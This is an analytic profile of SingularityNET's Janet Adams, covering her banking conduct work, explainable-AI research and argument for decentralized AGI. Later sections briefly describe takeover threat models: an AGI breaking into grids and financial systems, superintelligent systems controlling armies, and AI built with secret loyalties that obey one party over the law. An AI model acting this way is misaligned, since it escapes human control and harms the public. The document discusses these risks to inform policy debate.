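# Janet Adams of SingularityNET on decentralized AI governance

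## Janet Adams and SingularityNET

Janet Adams is a former bank risk executive who joined SingularityNET in 2021 and speaks for it in public as chief operating officer (COO). SingularityNET is a group of AI and blockchain projects that the researcher Ben Goertzel founded in 2017. (A blockchain is a shared ledger copied across many computers so that no single party can rewrite its records.) The group's long-term aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across most domains at or above human level. Adams argues that a broad community should build AGI in the open and govern it, and that a few companies or governments should not own it. She calls this approach decentralized AI, meaning AI whose code, computing power and decisions are shared by many independent parties instead of controlled by one owner.

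Many people in the cryptocurrency business make a similar argument, but Adams is unusual because she spent years at large banks in jobs meant to keep those banks from harming the people who depended on them, and because she has published research on explainable AI in banking. Her argument is partly a proposal to extend that kind of protection to a network with no single owner.

Adams also works for the project she advocates and has bought its token, a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain, so she could gain directly if the project prospers. Most of her interviews appeared in the cryptocurrency press. Much of the public record of her career comes from those interviews and from conference biographies, which speakers often supply themselves. These sources are good evidence of her views but weaker evidence of her achievements.

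### From systems testing to bank conduct

Adams worked in systems testing at British Telecom and at GE Capital, the former finance arm of General Electric. In banking, she first ran large technology projects that she says had budgets of $200 million and reached seventy markets. She then moved into regulation as global head of conduct at HSBC.

Staff in a bank's conduct function look for ways the bank itself could mistreat customers or distort a market. They review a product before it goes on sale to determine whom it suits. They also check whether bonuses reward employees for selling it to people who do not need it, and look for patterns in complaints. Such checks failed in Britain's payment protection insurance scandal, in which banks sold millions of policies meant to cover loan repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost work. Many of the buyers could never have claimed, and the banks later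 paid tens of billions of pounds in compensation.

Conduct staff normally work separately from sales teams. Internal auditors check the work of both, and an outside regulator can fine the bank or bar a manager from the industry. Adams describes the lesson she drew from the job as "ensuring you serve your customers, not taking advantage of them" in Waters, *SingularityNET COO Champions Decentralization to ‘Win the Artificial General Intelligence Race’*, an undated Cryptonews interview that seems to date from 2025.

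Adams later became head of risk and controls, and then head of AI, at TSB, a smaller British bank. She studied for a master's degree in AI from 2017 to 2019 and came across Goertzel's work in 2018. According to Mondo.NYC's *Janet Adams*, an undated speaker biography, she also created "the industry's first Conduct Framework for AI" for financial services. The biography names no bank that adopted the framework and doesn't compare it with earlier ones, so "first" is her own side's claim. She also started an informal group of women executives in 2019 to assess how AI would affect women's jobs, especially in developing markets, according to the biography.

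Her move in 2021 took her out of the setting where those controls had worked. In TechRound's *Founder of the Week*, a profile from about 2025, Adams contrasts the bank's "clear compliance protocols, defined roles and risk-averse culture" with the flatter organization she joined, and speaks of a "mindset shift from governance to innovation". She was talking about management style, but defined roles and compliance protocols are also much of what makes a conduct function effective, and a decentralized project needs something that serves the same purpose. Her own first contribution was to devise an internal system of semi-independent teams, or "pods", which she said was thriving four years later.

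### What SingularityNET is

Goertzel set up SingularityNET with David Hanson, the roboticist who designed the humanoid robot Sophia. Silicon Luxembourg reports in an undated interview with Adams that SingularityNET launched in November 2017 and is based in Amsterdam. On its About page, SingularityNET gives its mission as a "decentralized, democratic, inclusive and beneficial" AGI that depends on no central entity.

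SingularityNET is both a marketplace, already running, where developers sell AI services, and a research program meant to produce AGI. The founders envisioned that services from many developers would eventually call and pay one another, forming a network more capable than any of its members. The marketplace was also meant to let independent developers earn money without joining a large technology company or selling out to one.

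The marketplace uses a blockchain to store its registry, a public list of available services, and to handle payments. Payments go through smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that release tokens when set conditions are met.

### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a publisher wants software that summarizes articles. A developer has already added such a service to the registry and runs a small program, the daemon, beside it. The daemon handles authorization and payment and passes requests to the AI application, according to the code index Ecosyste.ms. The publisher finds the service in the marketplace, reads its profile page and tries it. Most services allow a limited number of free calls, according to SoftwareOne's product listing *AI Marketplace*.

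To go further the publisher needs a wallet, software that holds the keys to its tokens. The prices here are invented, but the steps are the real ones:

1. The publisher deposits 100 tokens in the Multi-Party Escrow, a smart contract that holds buyers' money, and sets 10 of them aside in a payment channel. The channel works like a bar tab between this buyer and this seller, with an expiry date.
2. Each summary costs 2 tokens. With the first request, the publisher's software sends a digitally signed note that lets the seller collect 2 tokens.
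3. The daemon checks the signature and the balance, hands the article to the AI application and returns the summary.
4. With the second request goes a note for 4 tokens, which replaces the first, and with the third a note for 6. These notes travel directly between the two parties. Writing each one to the blockchain would cost a fee and take time.
5. When the seller wants the money, the seller submits only the latest note. The contract verifies it, pays out 6 tokens and changes the channel's serial number, so that nobody can cash an old note again.
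6. The other 4 tokens remain for later calls. If the seller never collects, the publisher can take the deposit back once the channel expires.

Neither side has to trust the other very much. The seller can collect no more than the buyer has signed for, and a buyer who receives a useless summary can stop after losing 2 tokens. But the contract cannot check the quality of a summary. The AI application runs behind the daemon on computers the developer controls, and the ledger doesn't show how the model reached its output. This is a real limit for a project that promises open and accountable AI, because the marketplace decentralizes listing and payment but lets developers keep their services closed. Adams told Waters about a plan to go further with ASI Chain, a blockchain whose smart contracts would contain their own AI reasoning. At the time, it was running only as a test network for developers.

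The number of people who make such purchases is hard to establish. In an interview from about 2023, The Cryptonomist suggested to Adams that the marketplace seemed "not so busy", and Adams talked mainly about its potential and gave no usage figure. By the time of the Waters interview, Adams was citing more than two million agents, but these are programs rather than users, and they run on a platform that SingularityNET shares with its partners. SingularityNET's developer portal describes the marketplace as a beta version with a "curated" set of services, which implies that someone selects them. Work on the software has continued, with a change to the daemon's code as late as March 1, 2026. The network is meant to let AI systems find and hire one another, but API Evangelist's *SingularityNET*, a profile by a site that reviews programming interfaces, finds that the documentation suits human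 readers and offers little that a software agent can use directly.

### The token

Buyers pay in tokens, and holders can also vote with them. Early technical documents call the token AGI, and later ones call it AGIX. In 2024 SingularityNET and other blockchain AI projects formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI Alliance) around a merged token, which trades under the symbol FET. Both API Evangelist and QuickNode's *SingularityNET by SingularityNET Foundation* list FET as the marketplace's currency, while SoftwareOne's listing still gives AGIX, with PayPal as an alternative. Customers who use PayPal don't need a crypto wallet, but they rely on a central payment company, which the escrow was built to avoid.

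AGIX remained on the market after the merger. Toon (2026) reports in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* that an attacker created 900 million counterfeit AGIX in September 2026. The attacker used SingularityNET's bridge, a service that moves tokens from one blockchain to another by issuing them on the second, and the price of AGIX collapsed. A blockchain's records may be tamper-resistant, but anyone who obtains a bridge's signing keys can issue new tokens, which the ledger will still record.

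### OpenCog Hyperon

Goertzel is pursuing AGI through OpenCog Hyperon, an open-source research program in neural-symbolic AI. Neural-symbolic systems combine neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with explicit rules and logic. Hyperon is built around a knowledge graph, which stores facts and procedures as linked items. Different methods work on this graph. A neural network might extract a possible link between a drug and lower blood pressure from a medical article. A logic engine could then combine that link with others to draw a conclusion that the article never stated. Evolutionary learning, a third method, generates many candidate procedures, keeps those that perform best and varies them again.

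The team has written a programming language for this called MeTTa. MeTTa programs are stored in the graph alongside the facts, so one program can inspect and rewrite another. Adams calls MeTTa "the language of thought in programming". Goertzel's attempts at AGI go back to the Webmind engine in 1998.

Whether Hyperon can win what Adams calls the AGI race depends on what counts as AGI, and there is no agreed definition. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither specified a definition or a test. Goertzel leads that society, so it is hardly neutral, but the objection is fair. The same report records that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must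 work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, and 99.9% when the testers let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. Adams told Waters in the earlier interview that SingularityNET was "the only credible AGI contender". That claim is very hard to defend given Astra's scores, under any definition of AGI.

### Her job and Goertzel's

Adams told Waters that she is responsible for "everything outside AGI", and listed engineering, blockchain, cloud services, finance, partnerships, marketing and operations, along with narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. Future Blockchain Summit's *Janet Adams*, another speaker biography, adds investment, accounting and Deep Funding, a program through which the community finances outside projects. She therefore speaks from direct responsibility about how the organization runs and whom it works with, but passes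 on her colleagues' judgment about Hyperon's prospects.

Some published interviews make it hard to separate Adams's views from Goertzel's. The Cryptonomist attributes every answer in its piece to Adams, but the speaker uses the phrase "as an AI researcher" and describes working on Hyperon and at TrueAGI. CoinDesk's *Dr Ben Goertzel* lists TrueAGI among the companies Goertzel leads. Those passages are probably Goertzel's. The interview's forecast of human-level AGI within five to ten years may also be his, so it is best not counted as her prediction.

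Spin-off companies take up a good part of her work. IFA Berlin's *Janet Adams* names her as a co-founder of three: Zarqa, which builds language models with a neural-symbolic component; Rejuve Biotech, which looks for treatments for diseases of aging; and Cogito Protocol, which issues a "tracer-coin", a token designed to follow an index. The market for Cogito tokens is tiny. Toon reports that the attacker of September 2026 sold half a billion counterfeit ones for $30. The wider group also includes Singularity Compute, a for-profit supplier of computing power. *Joe Honan appointed Chief Executive Officer of Singularity Compute* (Harme, 2025) reports that the company received its own chief executive in September 2025. The project thus relies in part on conventional companies, although it campaigns against corporate control of AI.

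It is unclear whether Adams is still COO. Her latest dated appearance under that title is in The Future of Money's podcast episode *Are World Models the Future of AI?* (February 13, 2026). An undated biography in Global AI Show's *Hear from the top 1% in AI* also lists her as COO and as a member of the ASI Alliance's council. But in March 2026, SingularityNET's About page listed only two executives, Goertzel and the chief financial officer, Mario Casiraghi. Her absence from that short list is weak evidence that she has left, and no announcement of her departure has come to light.

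## Explainable and auditable AI: her banking research and her doubts about language models

In 2020, a year before joining SingularityNET, Adams published a paper on explainability, the degree to which people can understand why a system reached a decision. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, which payments look fraudulent and when to trade. Even when a model is accurate, the bank may be unable to tell a customer why it turned down their application.

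*A Type-2 Fuzzy Logic Approach to Explainable AI for regulatory compliance* (2020), by Adams and Hani Hagras, a professor of AI at the University of Essex, examines nine uses of AI in banking. Besides compliance, the paper's full title names two other aims, fair outcomes for customers and stable markets. Adams had been responsible for fair customer outcomes as a conduct executive. Hagras has elsewhere cited a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that risks can build up across the whole system if many institutions rely on models that nobody can interpret.

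Adams and Hagras proposed a framework in which the risk of each use determines how much explainability it needs. Under it, a bank might let an opaque model choose which savings advertisement a customer sees, but would need one that people can understand to refuse a mortgage. This is more practical than a single standard for every use, but someone still has to rank the risks, and the parties may disagree. In *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) found that banks and their supervisors differed over how far explanations should extend, and recommended separate requirements for the model and for the wider system around it.

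More recent interviews with finance practitioners, in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), broadly support matching the explainability requirement to how the AI is used. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that without explainability "you would just not get the approval". Another participant ranked compliance last because the tool was a prototype that already restricted the information it gave out internally. A third described weak local regulation, where regulators were not yet asking how models worked, so the pressure on banks to explain their models evidently depends on where they operate.

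### Rules in words

The 2020 paper compares three methods. Logistic regression multiplies each input, such as income or existing debt, by a weight and turns the total into a probability, so an analyst can see how much each input counted. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of such sums, and a loan officer can't interpret its individual weights. Type-2 fuzzy logic uses rules written in ordinary words such as "low" and "high".

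Hagras explains the method in *Towards Human Understandable Explainable AI* using the phrase "low income". With a sharp cutoff at $100,000, an income of $99,999 is low and one of $100,001 is high, which makes little sense to a human underwriter. Ordinary, or type-1, fuzzy logic lets an income be both low and high to some degree. An income of $150,000 might be low to degree 0.3 and high to degree 0.7, as if three people in ten would call it low. But experts at three banks would probably each give a different answer. Type-2 fuzzy logic preserves their disagreement by making the degree a range, here 0.3 to 0.5.

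An invented example shows how a rule uses these ranges. Suppose a lender has the rule "if income is low and debt is high, then risk is high". For one applicant, "income is low" holds to a degree of [0.6, 0.8] and "debt is high" to a degree of [0.5, 0.7]. The system multiplies the two lower ends and then the two upper ends:

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

The rule therefore applies with a strength of [0.30, 0.56]. A competing rule, "if the applicant has always repaid on time, then risk is low", might apply with a strength of [0.10, 0.20]. A simple system could compare the midpoints, 0.43 and 0.15, and class the applicant as high-risk. The loan officer can then point to the rule behind that classification. The strengths are not probabilities, so 0.43 does not mean a 43% chance of default.

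Such a system is readable only if it has few rules. If each of ten inputs can take one of three words, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations, and nobody can review a rule book of that length. Hagras acknowledges that large rule bases turn fuzzy systems into black boxes too. The software company Temenos sells a patented remedy, which it describes in *Towards the widespread adoption of explainable AI in Banking*. The remedy uses an evolutionary search to generate small sets of short rules and look for those that predict best.

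### Readable rules against neural networks

In the trading cases, Adams and Hagras found that fuzzy logic had the best precision on the whole data set. Precision is the share of a model's positive calls that prove right. If a model signals 100 profitable trades and 60 of them make money, its precision is 60%. Precision does not count the profitable trades the model missed. The whole data set included the examples the models had learned from. On the test data, which the models had not seen, neural networks did best.

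Test results are the better guide to new cases, because a model can fit past data closely by picking up chance patterns that won't recur. On this evidence, neural networks were more precise for trading, and the argument for fuzzy logic is its readability. Temenos makes a similarly modest claim in its marketing, that its models are "getting closer to accuracies of black box models".

When a trading model's rules are readable, a risk manager can see if a single rule drives a large share of a bank's trades, examine it, and ask what would happen if the market changed and the rule stopped working. A supervisor could also check whether other banks were trading on a similar one. With a neural network, they would have to infer such a pattern from the model's behavior.

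The study used public data, which makes it easier for others to check, but Temenos supplied the software it tested, and Hagras, one of the paper's two authors, worked for Temenos and had a stake in its success. According to Temenos' *Hani Hagras*, a company profile, he co-founded the explainable-AI firm Logical Glue in 2009 and joined Temenos when it bought the firm in 2019. According to a release carried by ANSA (2019), the Italian news agency, Logical Glue's system would be built into Temenos's banking platform immediately. Hagras became chief science officer and head of the AI unit, and FF News' *Hani Hagras* still listed both posts in April 2026. His position is no reason to dismiss the results, least of all the one that went against fuzzy logic, but an independent team should repeat the comparison before a bank relies on it.

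### What an auditor can see

An explainable model helps only if someone examines it. Adams also co-wrote *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) with 21 others, so her share in it is hard to judge. The paper discusses how outsiders and internal reviewers might check algorithms, and defines an audit as formal assurance that an algorithm is legal, ethical and safe. It describes a shift in attention from data protection to "algorithm conduct", a phrase that fits Adams's old profession.

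They sort the risks into four areas:

- **Privacy:** the system might leak personal or critical data.
- **Fairness:** it might treat some people or organizations worse than others without good reason.
- **Explainability:** its users and developers might not understand its decisions.
- **Robustness:** it might be unsafe or open to tampering.

Making a model more explainable may worsen its performance or reveal more about the people in its data, and correcting for bias may reduce accuracy. How much an auditor can discover about these trade-offs depends on their level of access, and Koshiyama and colleagues distinguish seven such levels.

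| Level | What the auditor can use | Typical application | Suggested oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indirect observation of the process, with a checklist | Sales forecasting | Guidelines |
| 2 | The model, without its real inputs | Cybersecurity | External audit or certification |
| 3 | The model and its inputs | Recruitment | External audit |
| 4 | Also the actual outcomes | Credit scoring | External audit |
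| 5 | Also control of the model's parameters | Facial recognition | External audit |
| 6 | Also the goal set for the model's learning | Algorithmic trading | Internal or external audit |
| 7 | Everything, or "white-box" access | Self-driving vehicles | Internal audit |

Credit scoring shows what one extra level can add. Suppose an auditor runs a new scoring model on 2,000 old loans, 1,000 from each of two districts. At level 3, the auditor sees that the model would have approved 700 applicants from the first district and 500 from the second. The 20-percentage-point gap could reflect bias or a real difference in repayment rates.

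Level 4 adds the repayment records. In the first district, 800 borrowers repaid, and the model would have approved 640 of them (80%). In the second, 600 repaid, and the model would have approved 420 (70%). The gap has narrowed to 10 points, but reliable borrowers in the second district are still more likely to be refused. The test also leaves out people the bank never lent to, because the bank has no repayment records for them.

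Less intuitively, the paper assigns the fullest access to internal auditors, presumably because companies are reluctant to show outsiders everything. Internal auditors work for the company under review, so a regulator may have to choose between a deeper audit and a more independent one. Koshiyama and colleagues wrote their survey to start a debate and did not test audits. Their access levels describe what an auditor could detect, but the survey does not measure how much harm audits prevent.

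### Her case against language models

By the end of 2025 Adams was applying the demand for explanations to large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In a talk at the Global AI Show in the United Arab Emirates, she said that industries that can't tolerate mistakes "cannot effectively deploy LLMs for any serious processing". She named finance, healthcare, education, aviation, manufacturing, and oil and gas.

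The quotations come from TeamDay's *Why 95% of AI Pilots Fail* (2026), an automated summary, so the wording may not be exact. Adams probably gave the talk at the show's Abu Dhabi edition. That edition ran on December 8 and 9, 2025, according to *Global AI Show Abu Dhabi 2025 Concludes as a Defining Platform* (2026), a press release in National Law Review.

Adams argues that LLMs hallucinate, producing false statements as fluently as true ones, and that they cannot explain their answers in a form regulators would accept. TeamDay's summary treats hallucination as inherent in neural networks rather than a fault developers can fix. Adams instead favors neural-symbolic AI, the approach behind Hyperon, and says it can reason and explain itself to regulators and executives. She has a commercial interest in this approach through Zarqa, the spin-off she co-founded.

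A June 2025 article from City St George's, a university in London, also argued that gradual improvement would not eliminate misinformation and bias from LLMs, but that neural-symbolic AI might. Ben Goertzel, Adams's chief executive, was more optimistic about LLMs' economic uses. In an interview recorded a month before her talk for Web3 CMO Stories' *Creating Benevolent Decentralized AGI at SingularityNET*, he said that they could automate "a vast percentage of the human economy", because most jobs repeat what people have done before. He does think that LLMs generalize poorly beyond their training data. But his claim about the economy is compatible with Adams's position only if most of the economy lies outside the industries she listed, which is hard to believe because they include manufacturing, healthcare and finance.

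### The 95% figure

Adams supported her argument with a finding she attributed to MIT, that 95% of generative AI pilots show no measurable return. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops protocols for AI agents. Adams called it "a very vast report". Between January and June 2025, the team interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects.

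The 95% figure seems to come from a chart about custom or task-specific AI tools, which shows that 60% of organizations had investigated such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully. If all three percentages refer to the same organizations, which the report leaves unclear, then 20 of every 100 organizations ran a pilot and 5 of those succeeded, so 75% of pilots failed. A 95% failure rate would also count the 80 organizations that ran no pilot. General-purpose LLMs did far better in the same chart, with 50% of organizations having piloted them and 40% having implemented them.

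The 95% figure also depends on how the report defined success. Challapally and colleagues counted a task-specific tool as successful if users or executives reported a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A pilot that saved a little money would therefore count as a failure, yet they wrote in the report's summary that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return". Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, made this objection and called on the team to release its data or retract the report. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, quotes Werbach at length and adds that the report discloses little about whom the team questioned. Raynovich has a competing product, a database of more than 130 corporate AI projects, and concedes that it favors successes. LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025)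 also calls the data behind the headline "scant".

High failure rates are plausible in themselves. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) compares the figure with the consulting firm Capgemini's finding that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global's finding that companies abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. These surveys measured different things, and the range of their results shows how much the failure rate depends on the definition of failure.

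The report Adams cites explains the failures differently, which is a greater difficulty for her argument. Challapally and colleagues call it a myth that the main obstacle is model quality, law or risk. They blame tools that don't retain feedback and don't fit into the way people work. Some of their survey results support Adams: respondents ranked concern about output quality second among the barriers, and 90% preferred a human for complex projects. But the report also describes financial firms saving $1 million a year on outsourced risk management, in one of the industries where she says LLMs can't do serious work.

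She also told her audience that 90% of companies claim to have implemented some form of AI. The closest figure in the report is that 90% of enterprises had seriously explored buying an AI product, which is a much weaker claim.

### How banks use AI in 2026

The NANDA team finished its research in mid-2025, and its main complaint was that AI tools had no lasting memory. The technology has moved quickly since then. The best recent account of AI in British finance is *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which Sheldon Mills prepared for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, from 140 written submissions and many meetings. Mills reports that retail financial firms have begun deploying AI for specific tasks, mostly with humans in the loop, and are now piloting and introducing more autonomous uses. He expects that by 2030 many could have AI in almost every function, including underwriting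 and compliance.

The review covers AI in general, so it can't show how much of this work LLMs do. It does describe agents, systems that use tools to take actions, as moving from near absence to pilots and deployment. That is hard to reconcile with a flat "cannot". But human oversight is common, which suggests that firms share some of Adams's caution.

Mills describes the change in terms of the human's role. At first, a person uses AI as a tool. With more autonomy, the AI recommends and the person decides, or the AI prepares an action and the person approves it. With the most autonomy, the AI acts continuously within limits while the person watches the results. Adams's objection is weak when AI is used as a tool, because an employee can correct a bad draft before it does damage, but much stronger when the AI acts continuously. Mills finds that accountability becomes harder to trace as autonomy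 grows, especially when models change over time and firms depend on outside suppliers.

The access levels in the audit paper help explain why. A bank that rents an LLM over the internet can feed it real applications and compare the answers with later outcomes, which is roughly level 4. The supplier keeps the parameters and training details to itself, and the bank has to test the model again whenever the supplier updates it. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would give the bank's auditors more control. They could change its billions of parameters, but would still be far from understanding them.

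### Being right and being explainable

Adams does not separate the problem that an LLM may give wrong answers from the problem that it may give answers nobody can explain. Making an LLM more accurate does not automatically make its answers easier to explain.

Systems built on LLMs now write research-level mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If the model hallucinates a step, the checker rejects it. People must still confirm that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove, but they don't need to trust the model or know how it found the proof. This shows that a system that tends to hallucinate can still be used where mistakes are unacceptable, as long as something reliable can catch its errors.

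Some work in a bank resembles this. Software can check whether a set of accounts balances, and an employee can compare the income an LLM extracted from a payslip with the payslip itself. A loan decision is different, because nobody can check at the time whether the applicant will default. The bank finds out months or years later, and only for the applicants it accepted. A rejected applicant also wants to know the reason, and a supervisor wants to know whether it was lawful, but high average accuracy doesn't establish either.

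An LLM can give a reason on request, but a plausible reason may not be the one that produced the decision. Hagras discusses a minimum standard for explanations of opaque models: they should at least match how the model behaves in similar cases. A bank could test an LLM this way. If the LLM says it refused an application because of high debt, the bank can lower the debt, change nothing else and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the explanation was false or incomplete.

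Neural-symbolic systems need the same scrutiny. When a logic engine combines stored facts to reach a conclusion, an auditor can follow each step. But if a neural network extracted those facts from documents, the auditor still can't see why the network read a document as it did, and a mistake at that stage will lead to a wrong conclusion even when the logic is valid. TeamDay's account of the talk names no regulator that has approved such a system for a high-stakes decision. The 2020 trading results also call for caution, because the human-readable rules were less precise on new data than the neural networks.

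## Her argument against leaving AGI to a few companies or governments

Adams expects AI far more capable than today's language models, and expects it soon. Her main worry is who will own it. She has made her argument in pieces, in interviews and talks since 2023, and it has five steps:

1. AGI is near. In October 2025 Adams said it was one to three years away. She told Waters, apparently the same year, that AI's capabilities were growing about tenfold a year and could be 1,000 times greater in three years.
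2. Whoever builds AGI first gains decisive power. Adams calls its development a "winner takes all race" in TeamDay's profile of her, from about 2026.
3. Every single owner is dangerous. A large company would use AGI to enrich a few people, a military would use it for war, and one government would gain power that nobody could check. Adams was warning about AGI in the wrong hands by October 2023, in Cointelegraph's *How decentralization can mitigate ‘dystopic’ artificial intelligence risks* (2023).
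4. Open development by many contributors is safer, and also faster than any one firm. Adams told Waters that a company that has to hire teams, set budgets and manage old systems "won't be able to keep up". She returned to the theme on The Future of Money in February 2026.
5. An AGI that takes its ethics from many people, and that people raise with care, may regard humans as "esteemed ancestors". Around 2023 Adams told Silicon Luxembourg that millions of people would help to train it.

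Adams does not want to stop AGI, which she expects to cure diseases, relieve suffering, and create more wealth than the internet and mobile phones did. A capable AGI would bring most of these benefits whoever owned it, since a cure works equally well whether a corporation or a cooperative discovers it. The benefits are therefore a reason to build AGI, but they support decentralizing it only because ownership affects how they are distributed, including who can afford a cure and which diseases researchers tackle first.

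### Has AGI arrived?

SingularityNET's forecasts for AGI have been fairly consistent. In BeInCrypto's *Blockchain Essential for Democratizing AI, Says SingularityNET COO*, from about 2023, the organization estimated that AGI was three to seven years away, or 2026 to 2030. Adams later gave a range of October 2026 to October 2028. In CoinDesk's *The human brain's edge is fading* (February 2026), Goertzel said humans would remain the better strategists for about two more years.

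OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, eleven months after Adams's forecast. OpenAI's Greg Brockman believes the company has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The AGI Society compared Astra with decades of proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to a robot making coffee, and found that researchers generally accept none of them as proof of AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI in unfamiliar environments, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The test's makers caution that even a near-perfect score would not establish AGI. Astra scored lower on practical work, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society found no direct tests of Astra for some other proposed abilities. Toby Walsh, an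 AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there must be "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra fails at.

Adams's forecast has held up well so far. By a loose definition, AGI arrived almost on schedule, and by a strict one, her forecast still has nearly two years to come true. But the leading candidate for AGI belongs to OpenAI. If Brockman is right, a large company was the first to build AGI, which makes her warning more urgent but also means that her remedy is coming late.

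### What grows tenfold

Adams does not say which quantity grows tenfold. *Trends in AI* (2026, updated November 5), from the research group Epoch AI, gives several candidates. One is the computing power used to train leading language models, which has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI puts the plausible range at fourfold to sixfold, and even sixfold annual growth would produce only a 216-fold increase after three years.

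Two other measures come closer. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculates that this length was doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It gives a similar rate for "effective" computing power, which counts software improvements as if they were extra chips.

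The post's author expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) uses METR's data to estimate a doubling time of 5.5 months, or about 4.5-fold a year, for closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The slowdown may have begun, though the two estimates may cover different periods.

| Quantity | Growth in one year | Growth in three years at that rate | Source |
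|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train leading language models | 5× | 125× | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | about 16× | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | about 3.3× | Epoch AI |
| Task length, early 2026 estimate | about 10× | about 1,000× | *METR Time Horizons* |
| Task length, closed models, September 2026 estimate | about 4.5× | about 93× | Mozilla |
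| Epoch Capabilities Index | +14 points | +42 points | Epoch AI |

None of these rows supports the claim, which TeamDay attributes to Adams, that AI will be "a thousand times smarter" in three years. A thousandfold improvement would take a model from one-hour tasks to 1,000-hour tasks, or about half a year of full-time work. That would transform many businesses, but a person who can manage a six-month project isn't 1,000 times smarter than one who can manage an hour's work. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, is closer to a measure of general ability, and it has risen in a straight line since late 2024. Its scale has no natural zero, so a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

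Her broader point still holds with the corrected figure. Growth of four- or fivefold a year is extremely fast, and laws and institutions change much more slowly.

### The advantage of coming first

The usual argument that the race to AGI is winner-takes-all is that AGI could do AI research. If capability grows tenfold a year, a developer with a three-month lead is about 1.8 times as capable as its rival. If AGI raised the pace to a thousandfold a year, the same three months would make the leader 5.6 times as capable, and it would keep extending its lead.

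The owner would also need a way to turn that lead into power. Goertzel told crypto.news that an AGI slightly smarter than humans could break into phones, power grids and financial systems, because most computers are insecure. He expected this to happen well before anyone could build an army of robots, since hardware takes time.

Events so far only partly support her argument. Thirteen models set records on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic, and the lead changed hands five times. No company has yet turned a lead into lasting control. But rivals have caught up through ordinary research, and they might not be able to do so once one company's AI is doing most of the research.

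Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, has a similar fear about concentration. In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, he described the danger that a handful of superintelligent systems would control armies and the information people see. Unlike in Adams's version, the AI systems themselves would hold the power, and their owners might not.

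### Companies, armies and governments

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought give the best independent support for Adams's third step in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that anyone who seizes a country has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI could do their jobs, a small group would no longer need their consent.

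They identify three dangers. A leader could deploy AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others later use, so that an army's software follows the orders of the company that trained it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that can design weapons or carry out cyberattacks. All three could happen in a company or a government, so Adams is right not to assume that public ownership is safe in itself.

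The third danger is already easy to picture. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI said in September 2026 that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The strongest AI may therefore be available only to its developer's staff for some time.

Yet Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mostly recommend stronger checks on existing institutions. They want rules against using AI to seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and access for several bodies that can watch one another. Banking, Adams's old profession, worked this way, though it sometimes failed badly, and a company with AGI might be much harder to restrain than a bank. Still, concentrated ownership under strict outside control is a serious alternative, and Adams has to show that decentralization would work better.

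### Open models and their makers

Adams's fourth step makes two claims, one about speed and one about safety. The best evidence on speed is the impressive progress of open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match earlier scores by closed ones. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap in cybersecurity is wider, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from October. These figures compare models that the public can use, so the gap with the companies' unreleased models is probably larger.

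However, companies make nearly all the leading open models. Lambert (2026) listed Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu as examples in a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*. These companies hire teams and set budgets, which Adams said would hold firms back. They also decide what to release, and could stop releasing open models.

Most of them don't share everything either. Lambert calls a model open source only if its training data and code are released along with its weights, so that others can study and rebuild it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none disclosed its data as fully as the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can run and change these models but can't fully check what went into them.

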